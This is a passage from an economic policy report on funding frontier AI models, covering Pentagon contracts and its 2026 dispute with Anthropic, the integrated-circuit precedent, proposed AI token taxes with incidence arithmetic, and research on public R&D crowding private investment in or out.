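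The developers' commercial revenue is far larger than the contract ceilings. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the $200 million ceiling equals a little over one day's revenue. If all four developers had earned their full ceilings in a single year, the $800 million total would have been 0.7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined yearly revenue.

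The military is also a minor customer next to the largest private ones. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, the company's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8 billion, or about $1.7 billion each on average. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

### How much the military would have to buy

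The table shows what the Pentagon would have to spend each year to change the outcome for the $20 billion model. It assumes that the orders run for both years the model is on the market, that investors discount them at 5%, and that serving the military costs 15% of revenue, the same share Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

| Aim | Gross profit needed per year | Purchases needed per year |
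|---|---|---|
| Close the $0.15 billion gap in the starting case | $0.08 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Close the $2.42 billion gap left by a strong rival | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Pay for the whole model | $10.8 billion | $12.7 billion |

A $200 million agreement that the Pentagon used in full over two years would be just enough for the first row. Even the small contracts of 2025 could therefore, in principle, have led a developer to build a model that was almost worth building without them, but no developer can forecast its profits that closely.

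To pay the full cost of a frontier model, the Pentagon would have to spend $12.7 billion a year on one developer, nearly as much as it requested for all autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. If investors saw a 10% chance each year that the government would cancel, the required spending would rise to $14.8 billion a year. Paying for one model from each of four competing suppliers would cost about $51 billion a year.

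These sums are still small compared with what a leading developer spends on research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending $19.4 billion a year on compute for research and future models. Covering that would have taken nearly $23 billion a year in military sales. The United States could afford this if Congress wanted it. But it would be a strange way to fund research, because the armed forces would have to find a use for an enormous amount of AI or pay for capacity they left idle.

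### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic reached a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

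Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

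The next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). That night, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Anthropic said that the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Roytburg, by mid-June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models and promised never again to be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

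The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a serious argument about the terms of use. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out, and feared that a restricted model might fail during one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without the designation, and the court cases were about whether it could go further than that.

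Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

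On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but contractors could still use Claude for everything else.

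On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In late November, while the petition was pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thought a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

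### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has an incentive to give a high figure, because it is asking courts to find that the government harmed it. A $2 billion loss would be about 6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts at $33.2 billion. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard.

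Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of damage from the dispute. Sacra estimates that it rose from a yearly rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. It might have risen further without the dispute, but Anthropic was short of computing capacity for part of that time, so it could probably give other customers some of the capacity that lost customers would have used.

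The publicity may even have helped Anthropic. The day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to LightSource. But consumers are a minor source of revenue for Anthropic. Businesses matter more, and they have more reason to worry. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

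The break with the Pentagon did not deter investors. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion on February 12, two weeks before the break. By May its valuation had reached $965 billion, and it rose again at the public offering in November. Rapid growth explains most of the increase. Still, if investors had thought the Pentagon could cripple the company, they would hardly have valued it at two and a half times as much three months after the designation.

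### A small customer with large legal powers

The Pentagon's purchases alone should have given it almost no influence over Anthropic. The full $200 million over two years would be about 0.15% of the company's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. The government's influence came from its power over other companies. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, and so left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

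Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents computing power from them and sells its models through their cloud services. If the order had survived in court and the government had enforced it literally, those companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic could have lost the computers it needs to serve all its other customers. An agency that provides a fraction of 1% of a developer's revenue could stop the developer's next model in this way.

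The threat makes military contracts less attractive to developers. If serving costs are 15% of revenue, a $200 million agreement earns a developer at most $170 million. If the developer also saw a one-in-ten chance of a dispute that would lose it $2 billion in other sales, its expected loss, after the same serving costs, would be $170 million too. It could refuse military work, charge more for it or accept the government's terms. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that at least one of Anthropic's rivals considered the work worthwhile, though it may have valued the political goodwill more than the revenue.

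The Pentagon also lost months replacing a model it had chosen and was already using. If other developers conclude that a contract can end in a blacklisting, some will put less effort into military features, which will make the hold-up problem worse.

Investors kept funding Anthropic and the company kept building models, so none of this overrode the market. But these events show that the terms of a government contract can matter more to investors than its size. For a developer that earns nearly all its money elsewhere, the main financial question about a military contract may be how much civilian business it puts at risk.

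### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

Supporters of military procurement can point to the success of the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first versions in 1958 and 1959. The early circuits were too expensive for most civilian products, but they were small, light and reliable, which mattered in missiles and spacecraft. The largest early orders were for the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the Apollo guidance computer.

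The economist John Tilton compiled the standard figures in a 1971 study of the semiconductor industry.

| Year | US sales of integrated circuits | Average price | Military and space share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% |
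| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

In 1967, civilian customers bought more than half of all integrated circuits for the first time. Government purchases kept growing, from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968, but civilian purchases grew from nothing to nearly $200 million over the same period.

Manufacturers learned to make integrated circuits more cheaply as they produced more of them. Dividing sales by the average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Over those years the price fell by about 23% each time the total number ever made doubled. Early military orders therefore paid for both the circuits and the experience that made the next ones cheaper. From 1962 to 1965, while the price fell by five sixths, the government spent only about $110 million on integrated circuits, or roughly $1 billion in 2026 prices.

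Private companies had already invented the product, and some of the fall in the average price came from civilian customers choosing simpler circuits in cheaper packages, so the figures don't prove that the military created the industry. Companies also invested in finding those customers. In 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some circuits below what they cost to make, hoping that larger sales would bring the cost down. The industry would probably have developed without Minuteman and Apollo, but some years later.

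The investment worked because the military was willing to pay $50 for something civilians would buy only at a few dollars. Frontier AI developers didn't need such a buyer, because they found their civilian market first and the Pentagon followed. CSIS quotes the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which planned for the department to be a "fast-follower" in AI where commercial demand was already driving progress.

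The government accounted for 72% of the integrated circuit market in 1965 and 37% in 1968. Anthropic and OpenAI sell about $118 billion a year to other customers. To match its 1968 share, the government would have to buy about $69 billion a year from those two developers alone, more than five times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy. Matching its 1965 share would take about $300 billion a year.

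Each integrated circuit became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, so temporary military purchases could make the industry self-supporting. Using a given AI model also gets cheaper, but each new generation has cost more to train, so a military customer's bill would keep growing.

The comparison works better for specialized military AI, such as a model that has to run inside a drone with little power and no connection to a data center. Few civilians may want such a product at first, and early military orders could pay for the learning that makes it affordable. But phone and car makers also want small, efficient models and may develop them before the military does.

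## Taxes on AI users

A government could fund the next frontier models by taxing everyone who uses the current ones. This would spare the budget, and it seems fair that the people who benefit from frontier models should pay for them. But users already do so through the prices that developers charge, so much of the tax revenue might be money that would have funded new models anyway.

### What a government could tax

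AI models handle text in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. A token tax adds either a fixed sum or a percentage to the price of each token. A subscription or cloud tax takes a percentage of the customer's bill for a service such as ChatGPT or for rented computers. A compute tax falls on chips, data centers or the calculations they perform, so a developer owes it even when a training run produces nothing it can sell. General taxes, such as those on income or on all consumer spending, also fall on people who never use AI.

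A fixed charge per token is hard to set because token prices change so much. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 5% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, and 50% when they cost $1. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that under a compute tax, a developer that halves the calculations needed to write a website's code would pay half the tax, although the code replaces just as much human work.

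Token and compute taxes also affect investment differently. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat a tax on tokens that people buy for themselves as a consumption tax, like a sales tax, and a compute tax as a tax on productive equipment, which discourages companies from building more. They would generally avoid taxing compute unless autonomous AI systems came to use much of the economy's output for their own purposes.

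Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt businesses from a token tax. They rely on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government should usually tax what people consume, not what firms use to produce it. If a law firm is taxed on its AI use, it may return to a slower method that takes more labor and is cheaper only because of the tax.

But exempting businesses would remove most of the tax revenue. Businesses paying by use account for 80% of Anthropic's sales, and a 5% tax on the rest would raise less than $0.7 billion a year at the company's third-quarter pace of sales.

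### What the proposed taxes would pay for

Hardly anyone who proposes an AI tax wants to spend the money on new models. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harm, to share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for government oversight. American politicians and executives who propose them mostly want to use the money to help workers who lose their jobs.

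Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his own economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a 10% surcharge, which The AI Daily Brief notes is roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg argues that millions of displaced people will need support while they retrain, and that the government should start saving money for this before deciding how to pay it out.

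The most detailed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that level. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a new Work Protection Administration would spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

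Casar, the bill's lead sponsor, explained the double calculation in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. He said that if the law taxed only tokens, companies could avoid the tax by changing what counts as a token. Some economists would rather tax corporate profits than something businesses use in production. Casar replied that profits may have little to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI use would raise more money as AI replaced more workers.

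| Proposal or law | What it taxes | Rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's suggestion (2025) | Revenue from model use | 3% | Redistribution, in a form he left open |
| Weinberg's proposal (2026) | Token charges | 10% | Support for displaced workers |
| Tom Steyer's plan as a candidate for governor of California (2026) | Data that large AI companies process | A fraction of a cent per unit | Public wealth fund |
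| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026) | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Public jobs program |
| Chicago's lease tax (in force) | Leases, including remote computing | 15% | City budget |

Some of these plans reverse the exemption that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that his tax would apply to large companies' use of AI and not to consumers (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow wants a token tax on commercial use to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Taxing businesses raises more money and is easier to defend to voters, even if economists consider it wasteful.

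Other plans would tax data centers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy they use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. The economist Simon Johnson favors a compute tax as a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation and opposes it for that reason in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A drop in AI sales would help a government that wants less AI use but hurt one that wants to fund models.

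Chicago already taxes AI use through an existing tax on leases. The tax covers the remote use of computers to process a customer's data, and its rate rose from 11% to 15% on January 1, 2026 (Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax Rate Increases in 2026* (2025)). Illinois Policy's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*, which opposes the increase, lists ChatGPT and Amazon's cloud among the services affected. The mayor had first proposed 14%, which the city expected to bring in about $1.1 billion a year from all kinds of leases. Because the tax is a percentage of the bill, no one has to count tokens to calculate it.

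Congress could pass an AI tax more easily than many AI regulations. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes. Republicans were divided over such a tax in June 2026. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that it would slow AI development or send it abroad, while Senator Josh Hawley called the idea "not bad".

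If Congress adopted the 3% rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would owe about $3.5 billion a year on their combined revenue of $118 billion. Even if Congress gave all of that to developers, it would cover less than a fifth of the cost of one $20 billion model each year.

### Who bears the tax

Tax incidence describes who ends up bearing a tax, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. A developer that owes $5 in tax on a $100 sale can charge the customer $105, or keep charging $100 and earn less. Its choice depends largely on how many customers would leave if the price rose.

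Suppose users spend $200 billion a year on AI and the government adds a 5% tax, which developers pass on in full. Prices rise by 5%. If use falls by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price, it falls by 7.5%. Developers' sales before tax then fall to $185 billion, and the tax raises 5% of that, or $9.25 billion.

Developers lose $15 billion in sales. If their gross margin is 50%, they save half of that in the cost of serving customers and lose $7.5 billion in profit that could have funded models. If the government spends all $9.25 billion of its tax revenue on models, total funding rises by only $1.75 billion, because developers contribute $7.5 billion less. Users pay more than five dollars in tax for each dollar of new funding.

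If demand is more sensitive to price, with use falling by 2% for each 1% rise, sales drop to $180 billion. The tax then raises $9 billion but costs developers $10 billion, leaving $1 billion less for models than before.

If developers pass on the whole tax, the new money is:

new money = S × t × (1 − e × t − e × m)

Here S is spending before the tax, t is the tax rate, m is the gross margin, and e is the percentage fall in use for each 1% rise in price. With a 5% tax and a 50% margin, the result turns negative once e exceeds about 1.8.

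The table also shows what happens when developers absorb part of the tax by lowering their own prices. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Fall in use per 1% price rise | Share passed on | Gross margin | Tax raised | Profit developers lose | New money for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 50% | $9.75 | $2.50 | $7.25 |
| 1.5% | All | 50% | $9.25 | $7.50 | $1.75 |
| 1.5% | Half | 50% | $9.40 | $8.33 | $1.06 |
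| 1.5% | None | 50% | $9.52 | $9.52 | $0 |
| 2% | All | 50% | $9.00 | $10.00 | −$1.00 |
| 1.5% | All | 85% | $9.25 | $12.75 | −$3.50 |

When developers absorb the whole tax, users pay the same prices and buy as much as before. The government takes $9.52 billion from developers and can at most give it back. If prices rise instead, users buy less, and at an 85% gross margin, close to Anthropic's, each lost sale costs developers so much profit that the tax reduces their profit and the tax revenue combined.

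These figures rest on generous assumptions. They assume that developers would have spent all the lost profit on models, but also that the government spends all its revenue on them and collects it at no cost. The $200 billion is well above what Anthropic and OpenAI take in, and the figures assume that one government can tax all the users it comes from. The fall in use is the least certain number. Irwin and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how much of a token tax companies would pass on. Anthropic's usage grew as its prices fell, but the models changed at the same time, so that growth doesn't show how much users respond to price.

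Developers would probably absorb more of the tax while chips are scarce. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and can sell all their output, it already charges about as much as it can without leaving chips idle. Adding the tax would drive some customers away, so the developer would have to lower its price to keep all its chips in use.

A tax that the government returned to developers in full would have the same effect as a 5% price increase across the industry. A developer that raises its price alone might lose customers to rivals, but a tax removes that risk by raising every developer's price at once. Developers would get the benefit of a price-fixing agreement, which competition law forbids them to make.

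The tax also changes who decides which models get built. In the first example, officials gain $9.25 billion to allocate, while developers and their investors have $7.5 billion less. A government could therefore take over many of these decisions while adding almost nothing to total funding.

If the money goes to displaced workers instead, developers lose profit and get nothing back. Under the same assumptions, a 3% tax would reduce both use and the hypothetical $20 billion model's profits by 4.5%. The model's shortfall would grow from $0.15 billion to about $1.0 billion. Helping people who have lost their jobs may justify the larger shortfall, but private investors would fund fewer models.

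### Television, roads and telephones

Governments have long earmarked charges on users for particular services. Three of these charges suggest how steady a fund for AI models would be.

British households need a television license to watch live broadcasts on any channel or to use the BBC's streaming service, and the fee supplies about two thirds of the BBC's income. The fee worked well while nearly every home watched live television. The number of licenses then fell from almost 26 million in 2018 to under 24 million in 2025, as viewers moved to services that need no license. The government also froze the price from 2010 to 2017 and again from 2022 to 2024, so inflation reduced the fee's real value. In 2013, Germany responded to shrinking use by charging almost every household, whether or not it owned a television. This gave its broadcasters a steadier income, but the charge no longer depends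 on use.

American drivers pay for federal highways through a tax on gasoline, which Congress last raised in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Inflation has since cut its value by more than half. Newer cars also use less gasoline, and electric cars use none. Since 2008 Congress has moved more than $250 billion from general revenue into the highway fund to keep it solvent.

Telephone companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which supports rural networks, schools and low-income customers. They usually add the charge to customers' bills. Regulators have kept the fund financed by raising the rate when revenue falls. As customers moved from long-distance calls to exempt internet services, the rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes an option to extend such contributions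 to the data center industry.

An AI tax would start with a growing base, unlike these three charges today. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue alone would have raised about $42 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $510 million a year later. But revenue can fall as quickly as it rises. Tax receipts would be highest in a boom, when investors are eager to fund models, and would fall sharply in a slump, when developers might need public money. A government could save during the boom, as Weinberg suggests doing for displaced workers, but it would have to leave a large fund untouched while developers and legislators asked to spend it.

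The telephone fund also shows what happens when part of an industry is untaxed. If half of AI spending moved to untaxed models, the government would have to double the tax rate to raise the same amount, which would double the remaining customers' incentive to switch.

### Foreign and downloadable models

A company can avoid a token tax by running an open model on its own computers, since it then buys no tokens. Suppose it pays a developer $1 million a year and could run a good enough open model itself for $1.03 million. A 5% tax would raise its bill to $1.05 million, so the company would switch. The developer would lose the whole sale, and the government would collect nothing. As open models improve, demand for developers' tokens becomes more sensitive to the tax, and the tax gets closer to reducing the money for new models.

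Casar's bill would make a company that runs an open model pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This use is hard to prove. A company can say it stopped hiring because business was slow, and many would use the same model both to help employees and to replace some of them. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as an unsolved problem and suggest research into tracking advanced chips, which would bring a token tax closer to a compute tax.

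Foreign models are easier to tax, at least when their developers sell openly. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the tax where the customer is, so a Chinese developer would owe as much on an American sale as OpenAI would. A tax on American data centers would favor foreign ones. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing abroad to wherever the tax is lowest.

Taxing sales where the customer lives would also let countries without AI developers raise money from AI. But they might have trouble keeping such a tax. When European countries taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure.

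A government also has to verify the token count. Models often generate hidden tokens while they work through a problem, and only the developer can see all of them. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep independent records and that auditors be allowed to inspect the model if other methods fail. But Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they aren't disinterested record keepers. A tax on revenue is easier to audit, though it misses AI that a company uses internally or gives away to sell something else. Casar's bill tries to close part of that gap by counting certain transactions between affiliated companies.

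### Users and nonusers

A 5% tax on AI users would add a dollar to a $20 monthly subscription. But most of the money would come from businesses, which would pass at least some of it on. A person who has never opened ChatGPT could pay through a higher insurance premium or accountant's bill, which weakens the argument that taxing users is fair because it spares people who don't want the product. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that consumers would ultimately pay a special AI tax and that it would be regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people.

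Today's users would also be paying for a model that other people may use more. Someone who relies on a cheap, older model for translation gains little from a new one built for scientific research. If the new model prevents cyberattacks, everyone benefits, including people who don't use AI. The case for charging users is strongest when the next model mainly improves the service they already buy, but then developers can usually charge them for it without the government's help.

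The federal government also gives large tax breaks to companies that build AI infrastructure. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in tax breaks in 2025, though not only for AI. If the government taxed AI users to fund models and left those breaks in place, it would be charging customers for something it already subsidizes.

General taxes would spread the cost much more thinly. Bloomberg Government cites an official forecast that corporate taxes will bring in $404 billion in 2026. If profits stayed the same, Congress could raise another $9.25 billion by increasing the corporate rate from 21% to about 21.5%. Nonusers would also bear part of this, as shareholders, employees or customers. But the price of AI would hardly change, so developers would keep nearly all the profit they would lose under a token tax, and almost all of the $9.25 billion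 would be new money for models.

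## What happened to private investment in industries the state paid for

If the government spent an extra $9.25 billion on AI models, total spending on them could rise by more or less than that, because companies might change how much they spend. Public spending can cause private investment to rise (crowding in) or fall (crowding out), and economists have found both effects in other industries.

### How public money changes private spending

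Public money crowds in private money when it makes private projects more attractive. A public laboratory may make a discovery that companies can turn into products, or a grant may let a start-up show investors that its idea works.

Public funding crowds out private investment most visibly when a company accepts a grant for a model it was going to build anyway and spends less of its own money. A state-funded competitor can also deter investors. For frontier AI, though, the most important effect is probably on prices, because chips, electricity and good researchers are scarce. Public money may make them more expensive without adding much to the work done.

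Suppose developers spend $10 billion a year on researchers, and the government adds $1 billion for its own project. The number of researchers would grow by less than 10%, because few people can do this work and higher pay does not quickly create more of them. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American patents from 1970 to 2019, finds that when patents in a field become 1% more valuable, only 0.14% more inventors apply for patents there. If AI researchers respond as weakly to pay, the extra $1 billion would raise salaries by about 9% and the number of researchers by about 1%. Developers that still spent $10 billion would employ 8% fewer researchers, and the public project would have hired most of its staff away from them.

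For small increases in spending, the share that pays for additional work is:

ε/(1 + ε)

ε is the percentage increase in supply for each 1% rise in price. With ε at 0.14, about 12% of the new money buys more work and the rest goes to higher prices. If ε were 2, 67% of the money would buy more work.

The supply of chips responds more to price than the supply of researchers does, but chip factories take years to build. A large government order for chips would at first mostly raise prices or make other customers wait. It could therefore crowd out private models for a year or two and still help later ones, once the new factories opened.

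Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this price effect in American research and development (R&D). Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and government funding raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, so the usual estimates of how much research public money produces may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

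### Defense research and private research

Governments and companies tend to spend more on the same promising industries at the same time, which makes public money look more effective than it is. To get around this problem, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, predicted each industry's public research money from its country's total defense research budget, which depends more on wars and politics than on the industry's commercial prospects. They then looked at what companies in the industry later spent themselves. Their data covered industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France.

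"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when public research funding rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by about 5% to 6%. Companies also employed more research staff, so higher salaries can't explain the whole increase. Private research in the same industry rose in other countries too, so an American program could also strengthen foreign competitors.

Each public dollar attracts more private money when the government starts with a smaller share of the funding. If the government and companies each fund $50 billion of an industry's research, a 10% increase in public funding costs taxpayers $5 billion and, at the lower estimate, brings in $2.5 billion of private money. If the government funds $20 billion and companies fund $80 billion, the same 10% increase costs $2 billion and brings in $4 billion.

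The estimate can't apply to an industry in which the government pays for very little of the investment. Federal agencies have committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $730 billion in 2026 alone. The estimate would imply that another $0.5 billion for Genesis would bring in more than $36 billion of private investment, which is not believable.

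Public spending can attract private investment too late to help with the next model. *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending* (Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò) found no clear response in the first few years after an increase in defense research. Private research spending then grew and peaked around the ninth year. By then, a developer that replaced its model every two years would be on its fifth. For the European Union countries it studied, the paper estimated that a one-time increase in public defense research spending of 1% of GDP would eventually bring in private research worth nearly 2% of GDP. But no country in the data raised its defense research budget by anything close to that much, and the sample included neither the United States nor China.

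### Small grants to start-ups

The best evidence on individual companies comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which 11 US federal agencies fund research at small firms. Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will win grants. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

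*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used this method and found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported that a $150,000 grant raised this chance from 10% to 19%. The award probably did not impress investors, because officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed. Companies seem to have used the money to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge.

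The grants also helped companies grow. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that winners had about 19% more employees, 15% more revenue and 11% higher average pay than they would have had without the grants. Young companies benefited most. Each earlier award a company had received from the program reduced a new grant's effect on its patents by about 20%.

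Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which did far less. It increased patents but had no statistically significant effect on employment, pay or revenue. Howell could not use the rankings for these larger grants, so she simply compared winners with losers, which should overstate the grants' benefits.

One reason may be which companies applied. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, reports that almost 40% of the first-round winners did not seek the larger grant, and that many of them had already found venture capital. To qualify, companies had to keep their original business strategy, and investors could not own more than half of the company. A public program for frontier models could have the same problem if its conditions drove away the developers that investors most wanted to fund.

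In 2018 the US Air Force began running two kinds of competition side by side. In conventional competitions, officials asked for a specific product, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft, while in open ones companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers among 2,283 companies that had never won an award from the program.

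Winning an open award of about $50,000 made a company 11.4 percentage points more likely to get a later military contract, 12 points more likely to raise venture capital and 8.9 points more likely to obtain a patent. The average rates were only about 17%, 7% and 11%, respectively. A conventional award was three times as large but improved none of these outcomes. It did make companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, a poor result for officials who wanted products they could use.

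Companies in the open competitions could adapt products they were already developing for civilians and show investors that the military might buy them. The defense company Anduril got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. The open competitions also attracted younger companies, but that does not seem to fully explain their results, because open awards also helped companies that had previously entered conventional competitions.

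### From $150,000 to $20 billion

The results from the early energy grants Howell studied may not carry over to frontier AI models. The hypothetical $20 billion model would cost about 130,000 times as much as one of those grants. The grants also helped companies that had trouble raising money, whereas Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November 2026. Even within the small business program, awards seem to have crowded out private investment at larger companies that won many of them.

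Howell's method also doesn't capture the effect on prices. Grant winners and losers hire from the same pool of engineers, so if a program drives up salaries, both pay more and the difference between them stays the same. A $150,000 grant is too small to affect anyone else's salary, but a $20 billion project would compete with every developer for staff and chips. Howell notes that the results also don't show what happened to total venture funding for energy.

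Investors who hope for enormous gains may also care little about a subsidy. Many US states give tax credits to angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into start-ups. NBER reports that the credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not appear to create more high-tech companies or jobs. One investor said, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." An investor who thinks a leading AI developer could be worth several trillion dollars would probably feel the same about a grant for 1% of a model's cost.

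Large programs can still attract private money, particularly if they increase the supply of something scarce. *Venture Capital Response to Government Funded Basic Science* examines the BRAIN Initiative, an American program to map the human brain. Start-ups in brain technology became more likely to get venture capital and raised larger sums at higher valuations. One apparent reason was that the program had trained more researchers whom companies could hire. Public money that trains AI researchers might therefore attract more private investment than public money that bids for existing ones.

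### Three large programs

Programs on the scale of a frontier model are too rare for statistical studies to be of much use. Three American cases show what can happen to market incentives when the state pays. The Defense Plant Corporation owned factories during the Second World War and leased them to private firms. Contractors run the country's nuclear weapons laboratories for a fee. NASA helped two companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

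| | Defense Plant Corporation | Nuclear weapons laboratories | NASA commercial cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied money | Government | Government | NASA and private investors |
| Who chose projects | Military and war production agencies | Government, with advice from the laboratories | NASA set the task, companies designed the vehicles |
| Who bore losses | Government, if a factory lost its value | Government, though the contractor could lose its fee | Companies for overruns, NASA for payments already made |
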